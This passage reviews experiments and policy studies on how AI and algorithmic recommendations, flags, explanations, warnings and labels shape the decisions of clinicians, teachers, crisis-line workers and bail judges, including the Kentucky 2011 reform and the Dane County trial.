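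Finally, L is only the reviewer's loss, and the person affected may lose far more. In the example, a reviewer who accepts a refusal without checking it saves 2 minutes and has an expected loss of 0.9 minutes. If a wrong refusal means 40 hours of appeals and lost income for the claimant, the claimant's expected loss is 0.03 × 2,400, or 72 minutes, 36 times as long as the check takes.

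## Describing a risk or recommending an action

A pre-filled field holds an answer. A designer can also stop one step earlier and display only a prediction, so that the reviewer has to work out what to do about it. Doing so means comparing harms. Suppose a worker on a crisis line reads that a caller has a 40% chance of becoming violent, and must send either medical staff or the police. Let p be the chance of violence, a the harm of sending police to a man who would have stayed calm, and b the harm of sending medical staff to a man who attacks them. Calling the police is the better choice if

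p × b > (1 − p) × a

which is the same as p > a / (a + b). If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50% and the worker should send medical staff. If an attack on the staff is three times as bad, the cut-off is 25% and the worker should call the police. A worker who sees "40%" has to choose the cut-off. If the screen displays "Call the police", the designer has already chosen it, and the worker may not know what it was. Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when they saw recommendations as well as predictions, though the predictions stayed the same, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*

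### Flags and instructions in crisis calls

The best-known test of the two wordings is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). In this online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police for each one. Participants were instructed to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

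The researchers randomly varied the man's race (Caucasian or African-American) and whether the summary identified him as Muslim. They also randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. One group saw no advice. The other four saw advice from a biased or unbiased language model, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Under the instructions, both messages imply calling the police. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups saw a recommendation to send it, while the flag groups saw no flag.

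The researchers made the biased model by further training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 2,000 short example sentences. The biased model suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men than for others. The unbiased model suggested it equally often for all groups.

Participants followed recommendations far more than flags. Adam and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of calling the police when the model suggests the police by the odds when it doesn't. The odds are the chance of calling the police divided by the chance of not calling them. For clinicians advised by the biased model, the ratio was 2.82 with recommendations and 0.87 with flags. If clinicians called the police in 30% of cases where the model suggested medical help, they would call them in 55% of cases where it recommended the police and 27% where its flag suggested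 the police. For non-experts, the ratios were 3.82 and 0.99.

The next table gives the odds ratios for a police call, comparing an African-American man with a Caucasian man, and a Muslim man with one whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What participants saw | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
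|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendations | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendations | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Unbiased flags | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Biased recommendations produced racial and religious disparities that unaided participants didn't show, and clinical training gave no clear protection. Biased flags produced no significant disparity, but this doesn't prove that the flags prevented one. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, clinicians' ratio for following the biased model was about 3.2 times as high with recommendations as with flags (95% interval roughly 1.8 to 6.0). Their racial disparity was about 1.4 times as high, but the interval was 0.8 to 2.4, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence that flags have less influence is therefore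 stronger than the evidence that they prevent racial bias.

Flags also had less influence than recommendations when the advice was unbiased. Clinicians' ratio for following the unbiased model was 2.74 with recommendations and 1.57 with flags, and non-experts didn't significantly follow flags from either model. Adam and colleagues aren't certain why clinicians followed unbiased flags and ignored biased ones, but they suggest that the biased model called for police involvement so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

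The researchers also caution that the unaided participants may have had biases that the experiment missed. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, for instance by mentioning that a man did not drink because he was a practising Muslim. A name, a voice or a photograph might have triggered prejudices that these descriptions did not. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from the non-expert sample.

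GPT-2's age matters little to the comparison, since participants saw only a short line of advice. The participants' attitudes may matter more, because they took part between May and December 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. A similar group today might trust the same advice more or less than they did.

### When a bare percentage changes too little

If a tool is good, it may be a drawback for it to have little influence on decisions. A hospital in Utrecht tried both describing a risk and recommending an action, using the same prediction of whether a patient would feel sick or vomit after an operation. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares the two studies, which the same team ran. The model used facts such as the patient's age, sex, smoking habits and type of surgery. Anaesthetists can lower the risk by giving preventive drugs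 during the operation, but the drugs have side effects.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's risk of nausea and vomiting on the screen throughout the operation or to work as usual. The anaesthetists treated about 12,000 patients from March 2006 to December 2007. The screen gave the risk as a percentage, with no advice about drugs. Anaesthetists who saw it gave about twice as many preventive drugs (rate ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.6 to 2.4) and directed them more towards high-risk patients. About 41% of their patients felt sick or vomited within a day, against 43% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop of 10 percentage points.

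The team suggested three possible reasons. The model may not have been accurate enough. Given one patient who would be sick and one who wouldn't, it assigned the higher risk to the right one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The anaesthetists may have given high-risk patients too few drugs, since they mostly stopped at two. Or the drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected groups of earlier trials. The team couldn't distinguish between these explanations with its data.

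For the second study, the team added a recommended treatment to the displayed risk, largely following international guidelines. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares patients treated before the change with those treated after it, 1,483 in all. Higher-risk patients received an average of 0.5 more drugs (95% interval 0.4 to 0.6). The odds of sickness fell (odds ratio 0.60 overall and 0.45 for high-risk patients). If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 would mean that about 31% were sick instead.

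Nobody randomised anaesthetists between a bare percentage and a percentage with a recommendation. The team had not planned to compare formats, and ran the second study because the first had disappointed them. Another randomised trial would also have been expensive. Doctors who see risks for some patients learn to estimate them for others, so researchers have to randomise doctors instead of patients. That requires more patients, because one doctor's patients tend to resemble each other. For the first trial, the team calculated that it would need 295 patients in each group if it randomised patients and 5,430 if it randomised doctors. Kappen and colleagues describe before-and-after studies as a cheaper alternative that is more open to bias.

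In this case the bias could be considerable. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first and received its results, so they knew that their earlier prescribing had not helped patients much. They might have prescribed more even without the recommendation. The second study also included only patients who stayed in hospital, while the first included day patients. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation probably caused the change, because prescribing and sickness both changed most in patients with the highest predicted risk.

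The recommendation may have helped because it took less thought to use. In interviews, anaesthetists reported that using a bare percentage took considerable effort, especially since they usually made this decision by intuition. They also had to weigh it against factors the model left out, such as a patient's risk of an irregular heartbeat from one of the drugs. With a recommendation, they still have to make that judgement, but they can start from a suggested number of drugs and adjust it. A recommendation also lets the designer set the level of risk at which drugs are recommended. The 2015 paper concludes that a hospital that wants to eliminate sickness must accept freer use of the drugs and recommend them at lower risks. The hospital would then be choosing between sickness and side effects for every anaesthetist who followed the recommendation.

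### One recommended treatment or several options

Few later studies have tested the wording. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies of how an AI's style of communication affects clinicians. A newer experiment complicates the case for less direct advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that less prescriptive displays made physicians worse at resisting bad recommendations. The researchers had expected these displays to help.

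In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Physicians treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about how much of each to give. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the software's output. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays: the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death, two or three treatments to consider, or up to three treatments to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

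| Display | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Showing a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than showing options to avoid. None of the three displays differed significantly from no advice, though the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The software performed poorly in these cases, which the researchers had deliberately chosen to be complicated. It had done better than clinicians overall in the records of 6,928 earlier patients, but not among some of the most complicated patients.

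Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the effect was about as strong when the advice was poor as when it was good. Their decisions improved because many of them also adjusted the recommended treatment. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. Unaided physicians chose those neighbouring treatments 25.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians who saw poor advice, those who chose a neighbouring treatment were far more likely to pick a top-rated one than those who chose something further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring treatment less often than unaided physicians did.

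Displays that listed treatment options worked less well. One physician wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid sometimes gave up good ones because the software had listed them. When the list was poor, the share of physicians who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

These results contradict Adam and colleagues less directly than they seem to. All three sepsis displays named treatments, so none merely described a risk. The physicians could also accept half of a recommendation, which someone choosing between an ambulance and the police can't do. In both experiments, a direct recommendation drew people towards the named action whether or not it was right, but in the sepsis cases a better treatment often lay close to the recommended one. That may not hold for other patients, because the sepsis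 experiment used only six cases. Its "correct" answers came from specialists' ratings, not patients' survival, and most of the physicians worked in academic hospitals.

### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

Benk and Miller found the lower evidence thresholds in an experiment with 290 British online workers, who judged whether a proposed theme connected some of the 16 words in a puzzle. The experiment used prepared GPT-4 answers that were right 70% of the time. It compared five displays. One had no AI help, and another let participants explore the evidence but gave no recommendation. The other three gave a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations.

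Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly across the five groups. However, the threshold c was lower than in the unaided group for all three groups that saw a recommendation, by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.21 when it came with the exploration tool and 0.34 when it came with the explanation. The threshold stayed close to the unaided level in the group that explored evidence without a recommendation.

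Whether lowering the threshold is harmful depends on where it started. The unaided participants were strict, with a c of about 1.16. If their sensitivity was 1, they would have accepted 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise these shares to 37% and 9%. If missing a real theme is as bad as accepting a false one, and real and false themes are equally common, the best value of c is 0, so the recommendation moved participants towards a better threshold. In a fraud office where a false accusation is much worse than a missed fraud, the same shift could do harm.

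The thresholds of participants who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also dropped from the ten practice puzzles, which gave feedback, to the ten test puzzles, which did not. So the influence may grow with use. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones but had the same thresholds as everyone else. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their data do not fully support this, because all the participants were lay people solving word puzzles.

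The display without a recommendation is similar to a condition the Los Angeles court trial did not test, in which staff would see quoted evidence without a verdict. This display did not shift the threshold, but participants spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw the recommendation alone. Court staff with four minutes for each file may not have that extra time.

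### Adding an explanation

Designers often add an explanation, hoping reviewers will notice when the advice is wrong. In the word puzzles, participants who saw an explanation had the lowest threshold, though the uncertainty cues may have contributed. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested an explanation with 86 intensive care doctors, who each chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis patients in 16 trials. In some trials the doctors saw the case alone. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient measurements that had most influenced them.

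The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by 90 ml per hour from those doctors chose without help, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85. Both shifts were significant, and the difference between them was negligible. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted them by 70, which was not significant. The researchers counted shifts in either direction, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some shift even without any influence. Vasopressor doses followed the same pattern. Decision times were almost the same in all four conditions, which suggests that doctors did not study the explanation closely.

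Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more. Asking reviewers whether explanations help them may therefore tell a designer little about how the explanations affect decisions. Some doctors said the measurements listed in the explanations made no medical sense, so a better explanation might have had more effect. Because nobody knows the right dose in such cases, the experiment can't show whether following the AI was good for patients.

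The result fits Green and Chen's finding that an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy in either of their tasks. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on antidepressant prescribing, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. Most explanations in these experiments may have given reviewers nothing they could check. The Los Angeles assistant's quotations linked to the original page, so a student could compare the two, while a list of influential measurements shows only what the software relied on.

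### Warnings about the tool

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing if the score did not alone determine the sentence and judges received written warnings about its shortcomings (EPIC, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, 2016). Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They showed fifty past cases to 878 American lay people who had served on juries. For each case, the researchers knew whether the defendant had offended again within two years.

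The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or help them identify the defendants who offended again. Simplifying the language or adding that the tool's accuracy was low made no difference. Only a much stronger intervention, which combined feedback on the true outcome, payment for correct answers and bold graphical warnings, had a clear effect. Participants then followed the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth.

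*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a set of experiments with a more encouraging result. In the first, 175 students classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. Each sample came with a recommendation from an invented AI, which was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy.

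Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more as the task went on. By the second half of the assisted phase, they made significantly more errors on the 40% samples than students who had read "20% wrong". The abstract concludes that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin, because the "80% correct" group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the tendency to pick up the AI's bias. In the third, warned students still made more errors with the AI than students working without it.

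The two sets of results probably differ because the students could check the advice by looking at the picture to see which colour predominated, while the jurors could not tell from a defendant's file whether he would offend again. In the checking model, a warning raises p, the reviewer's estimate of how often the software is wrong, but does not change d, the chance that a check will reveal the error. Where d is close to zero, a reviewer who distrusts the tool can only reject some of its advice at random, or on some other basis that may be worse. The students' estimates support this reading. Those who received no information about accuracy guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they did not use that knowledge to look for its errors, and they followed its errors more than the other groups did.

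### Advice from a person or from an AI

The screen can also state who produced the advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on this label with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a plainly mistaken grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly labeled the wrong grade as coming from a colleague or from an AI, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

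The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. When the given grade was too harsh, the average distance was 1.38 points with the colleague's label and 1.58 with the AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the distance was 0.30 points greater with the AI label, or 22% of the distance with the colleague's label. The AI label therefore made teachers more likely to let an unfairly low grade stand. When the given grade was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's, and the difference was not significant.

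The label mattered less than the error that appeared under both labels. The initial grade was 3 points off, and the teachers' own grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, even though the right and wrong answers were listed in front of them. Some of that error may come from anchoring on the 5, and some from generosity, since many teachers hesitate to give a 2. The experiment can't separate the two because no group graded the exercise without seeing an initial grade.

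Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers afterwards how able, fair and responsible they thought the grader was. They conclude that perceived ability explains about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, because strict marking makes an AI seem competent. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even in the harsh version, though by a smaller margin, and it is hard to see how a lower rating could make them defer more. The researchers themselves call the analysis suggestive, since the teachers gave their ratings after choosing a grade. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

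Other studies don't show a consistent effect of labelling advice as AI-generated. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators moved strongly towards GPT-4's labels whether or not they knew an AI had produced them. Nagendran and colleagues' doctors responded more to the AI than to other doctors, but the advice also differed in content, because the other doctors' doses were real prescriptions. Nagendran and colleagues also describe a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which specialists were more confident but no more accurate when the advice had an AI label.

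## Recommendations and the cost of disagreeing

The crisis-line formula weighed harm to the caller against harm to the medical staff, but reviewers also have their own interests at stake. If a judge releases a defendant without bail and he robs someone, the judge may read about it in the newspaper, but a judge who sets bail the defendant can't pay will never learn whether he would have robbed anyone. A recommendation can change how much blame a judge faces for the visible kind of mistake, because the judge can point to it afterwards. The best evidence that this matters comes from Kentucky, where judges could hear risk bands before the state began recommending what to do about them.

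### Kentucky before and after June 2011

When police in Kentucky book someone into jail, a state pretrial officer calculates a risk score. Within 24 hours the officer phones a judge, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets a bail decision in a few minutes, with neither the defendant nor a prosecutor on the line. In 2011 the score came from twelve yes-or-no questions and ran from 0 to 24. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the score itself.

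From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant in the low and moderate risk bands. It made no recommendation for the high band. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". About 90% of cases fell in the two lower bands, where judges had been releasing only 31% of defendants without money bail, so the recommendation was far from their usual practice.

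Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The scoring rules stayed the same, so if recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, decisions should not have changed. The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Albright left out the many misdemeanours for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that would have changed the mix of people reaching the judges.

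The difference-in-differences analysis compares the low and moderate bands, which gained a recommendation, with the high band, which did not. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points (about 50%, from a base of 31%) in the lower bands relative to the high band. The increase was between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Release rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period because Kentucky had revised the scoring in March.

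### Correcting for judges who had ignored the bands

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for the one with 13. At 14 points, the judge also hears "high" instead of "moderate", and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises from about 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the jump in lenient decisions at the cut-off in each period and subtracted one from the other.

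| Cut-off | What changes there | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 or 14 points) | The band and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 or 6 points) | The band only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points (not significant) |

Judges released without money bail 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%. This is an upper limit on the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the bands, which some may have ignored until then. Part of the increase could come from those judges hearing the word "moderate" for the first time.

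The cut-off between low and moderate helps show how often judges had ignored the bands before the law. The recommendation is the same on both sides of it, so any jump there comes from the band. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the bands in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). At the upper cut-off, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" can then make a difference of at most 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.80). The band was new in the other 20% of cases, which accounts for at most 1.6 points of the measured effect (0.20 × 8.1). That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, a relative rise of 30% to 40% for cases near the upper cut-off.

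The lower end of this range depends heavily on the 80%, which comes from a noisy comparison. If judges had used the bands in only half of cases, the new information could explain all 6.2 points by the same arithmetic. So Albright's other check is important. It looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors, about 7% of cases. Any judge could tell from the phone call that they were low risk, so the "low" label gave the judge almost no new information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 points in this group, from 66%.

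Both checks suggest that the recommendation itself changed decisions. This finding may not apply to every on-screen recommendation, because this one came from a legislature. Judges may have treated it as the will of the state, and a vendor's advice might influence them less.

### A model of the judge's own costs

Albright's explanation is about blame. In the model, a judge who sets money bail ("harsh" bail) may cause someone to be detained, which has some cost to the judge's reputation. A judge who releases a defendant without money bail pays a price if the defendant then offends or misses court. If a defendant on harsh bail offends, the judge pays nothing, because strictness looks right in hindsight. The expected cost of harsh bail is therefore the chance that it leads to detention times the cost of detaining someone. The expected cost of lenient bail is the chance of misconduct times the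 cost of a visible mistake. The judge chooses harsh bail when

cost of detaining / cost of a visible mistake < chance of misconduct if released / chance that harsh bail leads to detention

Suppose that detaining someone costs the judge 1 unit and a visible mistake costs 5. The defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, and harsh bail would lead to detention 40% of the time. The ratio of the two costs is 1/5, or 0.20, which is below the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, so the judge sets harsh bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge can share the blame with it. If that cuts the cost of a visible mistake from 5 to 3, the cost ratio rises to 0.33, which exceeds 0.25, and the judge releases the defendant even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

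Without the recommendation, this judge sets harsh bail for anyone with more than an 8% chance of misconduct (0.40 × 0.20). With it, the threshold is about 13%, so the recommendation changes decisions only for defendants between 8% and 13%. In a county with few defendants in that range, the same recommendation would appear to have no effect.

A recommendation to detain should work in the opposite direction. If ignoring it raised the cost of a visible mistake from 5 to 8, the line would fall to 5%. Albright offers some supporting anecdotes. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist told a reporter, "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". Judges in New York have remarked in court that they released people only because the law forced them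 to.

The anecdotes are the only direct evidence about blame. Albright's estimates rule out the possibility that the recommendation worked purely by informing judges. They are consistent with judges using it as cover against blame, but they would look much the same if judges felt they ought to respect a new law. In an interview for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright says cautiously that some of the blame "may go to the legislature". Effort is a less likely explanation, since an override took a few words on a call that was already under way.

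### Recommendations that alter preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) offer a more general theory, which Albright summarises. In their model, a recommendation can change the decision-maker's preferences as well as their beliefs about the case. Preferences might change because of blame, or because the recommendation acts as a reference point, as a pre-filled field does.

A caseworker who counts a wrongly accepted recommendation as a loss of 10, and a wrongly rejected one as a loss of 20 because rejecting it was her own decision, will reject a recommendation only when she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. If the two losses were equal, she would reject it at anything over one-half, even though her beliefs about the case would be the same. According to Albright, the theory also implies that recommendations can be useful when the designer and reviewer disagree about how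 bad each error is, since a recommendation can bring the reviewer's choices closer to the designer's aims. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose view of the errors is better.

Older evidence comes from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments based on the offence and the offender's record. Officials work out the range on a form and sometimes make arithmetical mistakes, which Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used as a natural experiment. Suppose two offenders have the same record and offence, but one gets a recommendation that is six months too long because someone added up the points wrongly. The mistake has nothing to do with what he did, so a longer sentence for him must come from the recommendation. Bushway and colleagues found that mistakenly high or low recommendations did affect sentences.

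Their study supports the view that advisory numbers move judges, but it is less helpful in explaining why, because a judge who didn't notice the mistake may have believed that the offender deserved a longer sentence. Albright's design is better suited to separating the effect of judges' beliefs from the cost of disagreeing, because the Kentucky judges already had the prediction.

### What happened in Kentucky afterwards

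Albright's data end in June 2013, but Megan Stevenson, a law professor, had already studied the same reform over a longer period in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that she found release without money bail rose 13 percentage points in the first months, close to Albright's estimate, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site.

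If the recommendation protected judges from blame, it is not obvious why that protection should fade. Perhaps judges were at first unsure how strictly the legislature would hold them to the new law, then learned that nobody objected when they overrode the recommendation. Perhaps a few well-publicised crimes reminded them that the public would still blame them. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the recommendation was then based on different predictions. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

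The reform also increased releases less than it changed bail decisions. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Before the reform, many defendants who were required to pay bail paid it and went home, so dropping the requirement saved such defendants money without changing where they waited for trial.

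According to the same report, the median Kentucky judge released 37% of defendants in the two lower bands without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Yet Albright's estimate implies that agreement rose from 31% to about 46% after the law, so judges still disagreed with more than half of the recommendations even though the recommendations had a large effect.

Judges elsewhere have also overridden recommendations freely. The median judge in Virginia diverted only about 40% of the offenders whom a risk assessment recommended for diversion from incarceration, according to the American Constitution Society. *Judging Risk*, a law review study, describes judges' use of risk assessment as "highly variable" and their attitudes to it in sentencing as quite divided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review mainly American research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that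 decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their literature search was not exhaustive, and most of the studies measure the effect of a whole reform rather than of a recommendation alone.

### The Dane County trial in full

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, whose early data gave an influence of 5.6 points, produced several reports. If the case number was even, court staff gave the judge, called a commissioner there, a printout with the Public Safety Assessment and a non-binding recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and often heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

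*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first year of cases and found that the assessment had "little overall impact" on decisions. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky, and it had little effect on racial differences. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) used a slightly larger set of 2,262 arrests and found mild but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendation. It also found that the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case with the printout, an effect that averages conceal.

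The final results, which cover all 30 months of the trial, show modest but significant changes toward the recommendations (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, a score at which the tool recommends cash bail, 45% could leave on a signature when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge did not. Almost all of the difference was in bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30% with the printout.

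The printout made no significant difference to new charges, failures to appear, violent offences, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. With it, 28% of defendants faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where rates of missing court were similar across the range of scores. Bail itself also seems to have influenced few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

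If the printout changed the decision in about 5.6% of cases, and 5% of people respond to the decision, it changed behaviour in roughly 0.3% of cases, or about three in every thousand arrests. Some of these changes would be extra offences and others would be offences avoided. No trial of this size could have detected such an effect, and the result would have been much the same however often the judge had followed the advice.

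### Why Kentucky moved more than Dane County

Kentucky and Dane County look less different after accounting for the share of decisions that a recommendation could have changed. A recommendation can only change decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, and these made up 69% of the cases with a recommendation in Kentucky and about 30% in Dane County.

| | Kentucky, low and moderate bands | Dane County, all cases |
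|---|---|---|
| Decisions against the recommendation, without it | 69% | 30.1% |
| Decisions against the recommendation, with it | about 54% | 24.5% |
| Influence | about 15 points | 5.6 points |
| Share of disagreements that the recommendation removed | about 22% | about 19% |

In both places the recommendation turned about one in five disagreements into agreement, though the Dane County figure could be anywhere from 6% to 32%. The comparison is also rough because Kentucky's judges could already hear a prediction, while the judge in Dane County received the prediction and the recommendation together, which should have had more effect.

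The average effect also depends on the direction of the advice. Kentucky's legislature recommended only leniency, so every change moved the average in the same direction. In Dane County, the stricter and more lenient changes offset each other, which helps explain why Imai and colleagues found so little overall impact.

Albright's model suggests that advice to release should sway judges more than advice to impose cash bail, because it gives cover to a judge who wants to release someone but fears the consequences. Cover can't do much for a judge who is already willing to take that risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, without the printout, the Dane County judge ordered release on a signature against the tool's recommendation in 20.7% of all cases and imposed cash bail against it in 9.4%, so the judge was more lenient than the tool in most disagreements. Showing the printout removed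 about 23% of the disagreements in which the tool advised release and about 15% of those in which it advised cash bail. The difference fits the model, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

A recommendation probably matters most when the judge is undecided. In one Dane County hearing, a man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for release on a signature. The presiding official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", according to PBS Wisconsin. Judges may be undecided less often after a hearing with lawyers on both sides than after a phone call of a few minutes, which could be another reason why recommendations had a larger effect in Kentucky.

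### How well judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines whether judges are right to override recommendations so often, using bail decisions in an American city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw a risk score, a recommendation and the details behind it. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2024 summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

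A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is up to the judge. They may also disagree about which defendants are risky, and that judgment can be right or wrong. To isolate the second kind of disagreement, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they compared those releases with the 70 defendants the algorithm scored as safest. In signal detection terms, this holds the evidence threshold fixed and compares sensitivity.

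The 70 people the algorithm would release include some whom the judge detained, so nobody saw what they would have done if free. Studies of this kind get around this by using the roughly random assignment of cases to stricter or more lenient judges. A lenient judge's records show how many of the people a strict judge would have detained went on to offend.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices would have had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points lower on average, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The two groups were similar in age, politics and experience in office, but the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The stronger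 ones considered relevant facts that the algorithm left out, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

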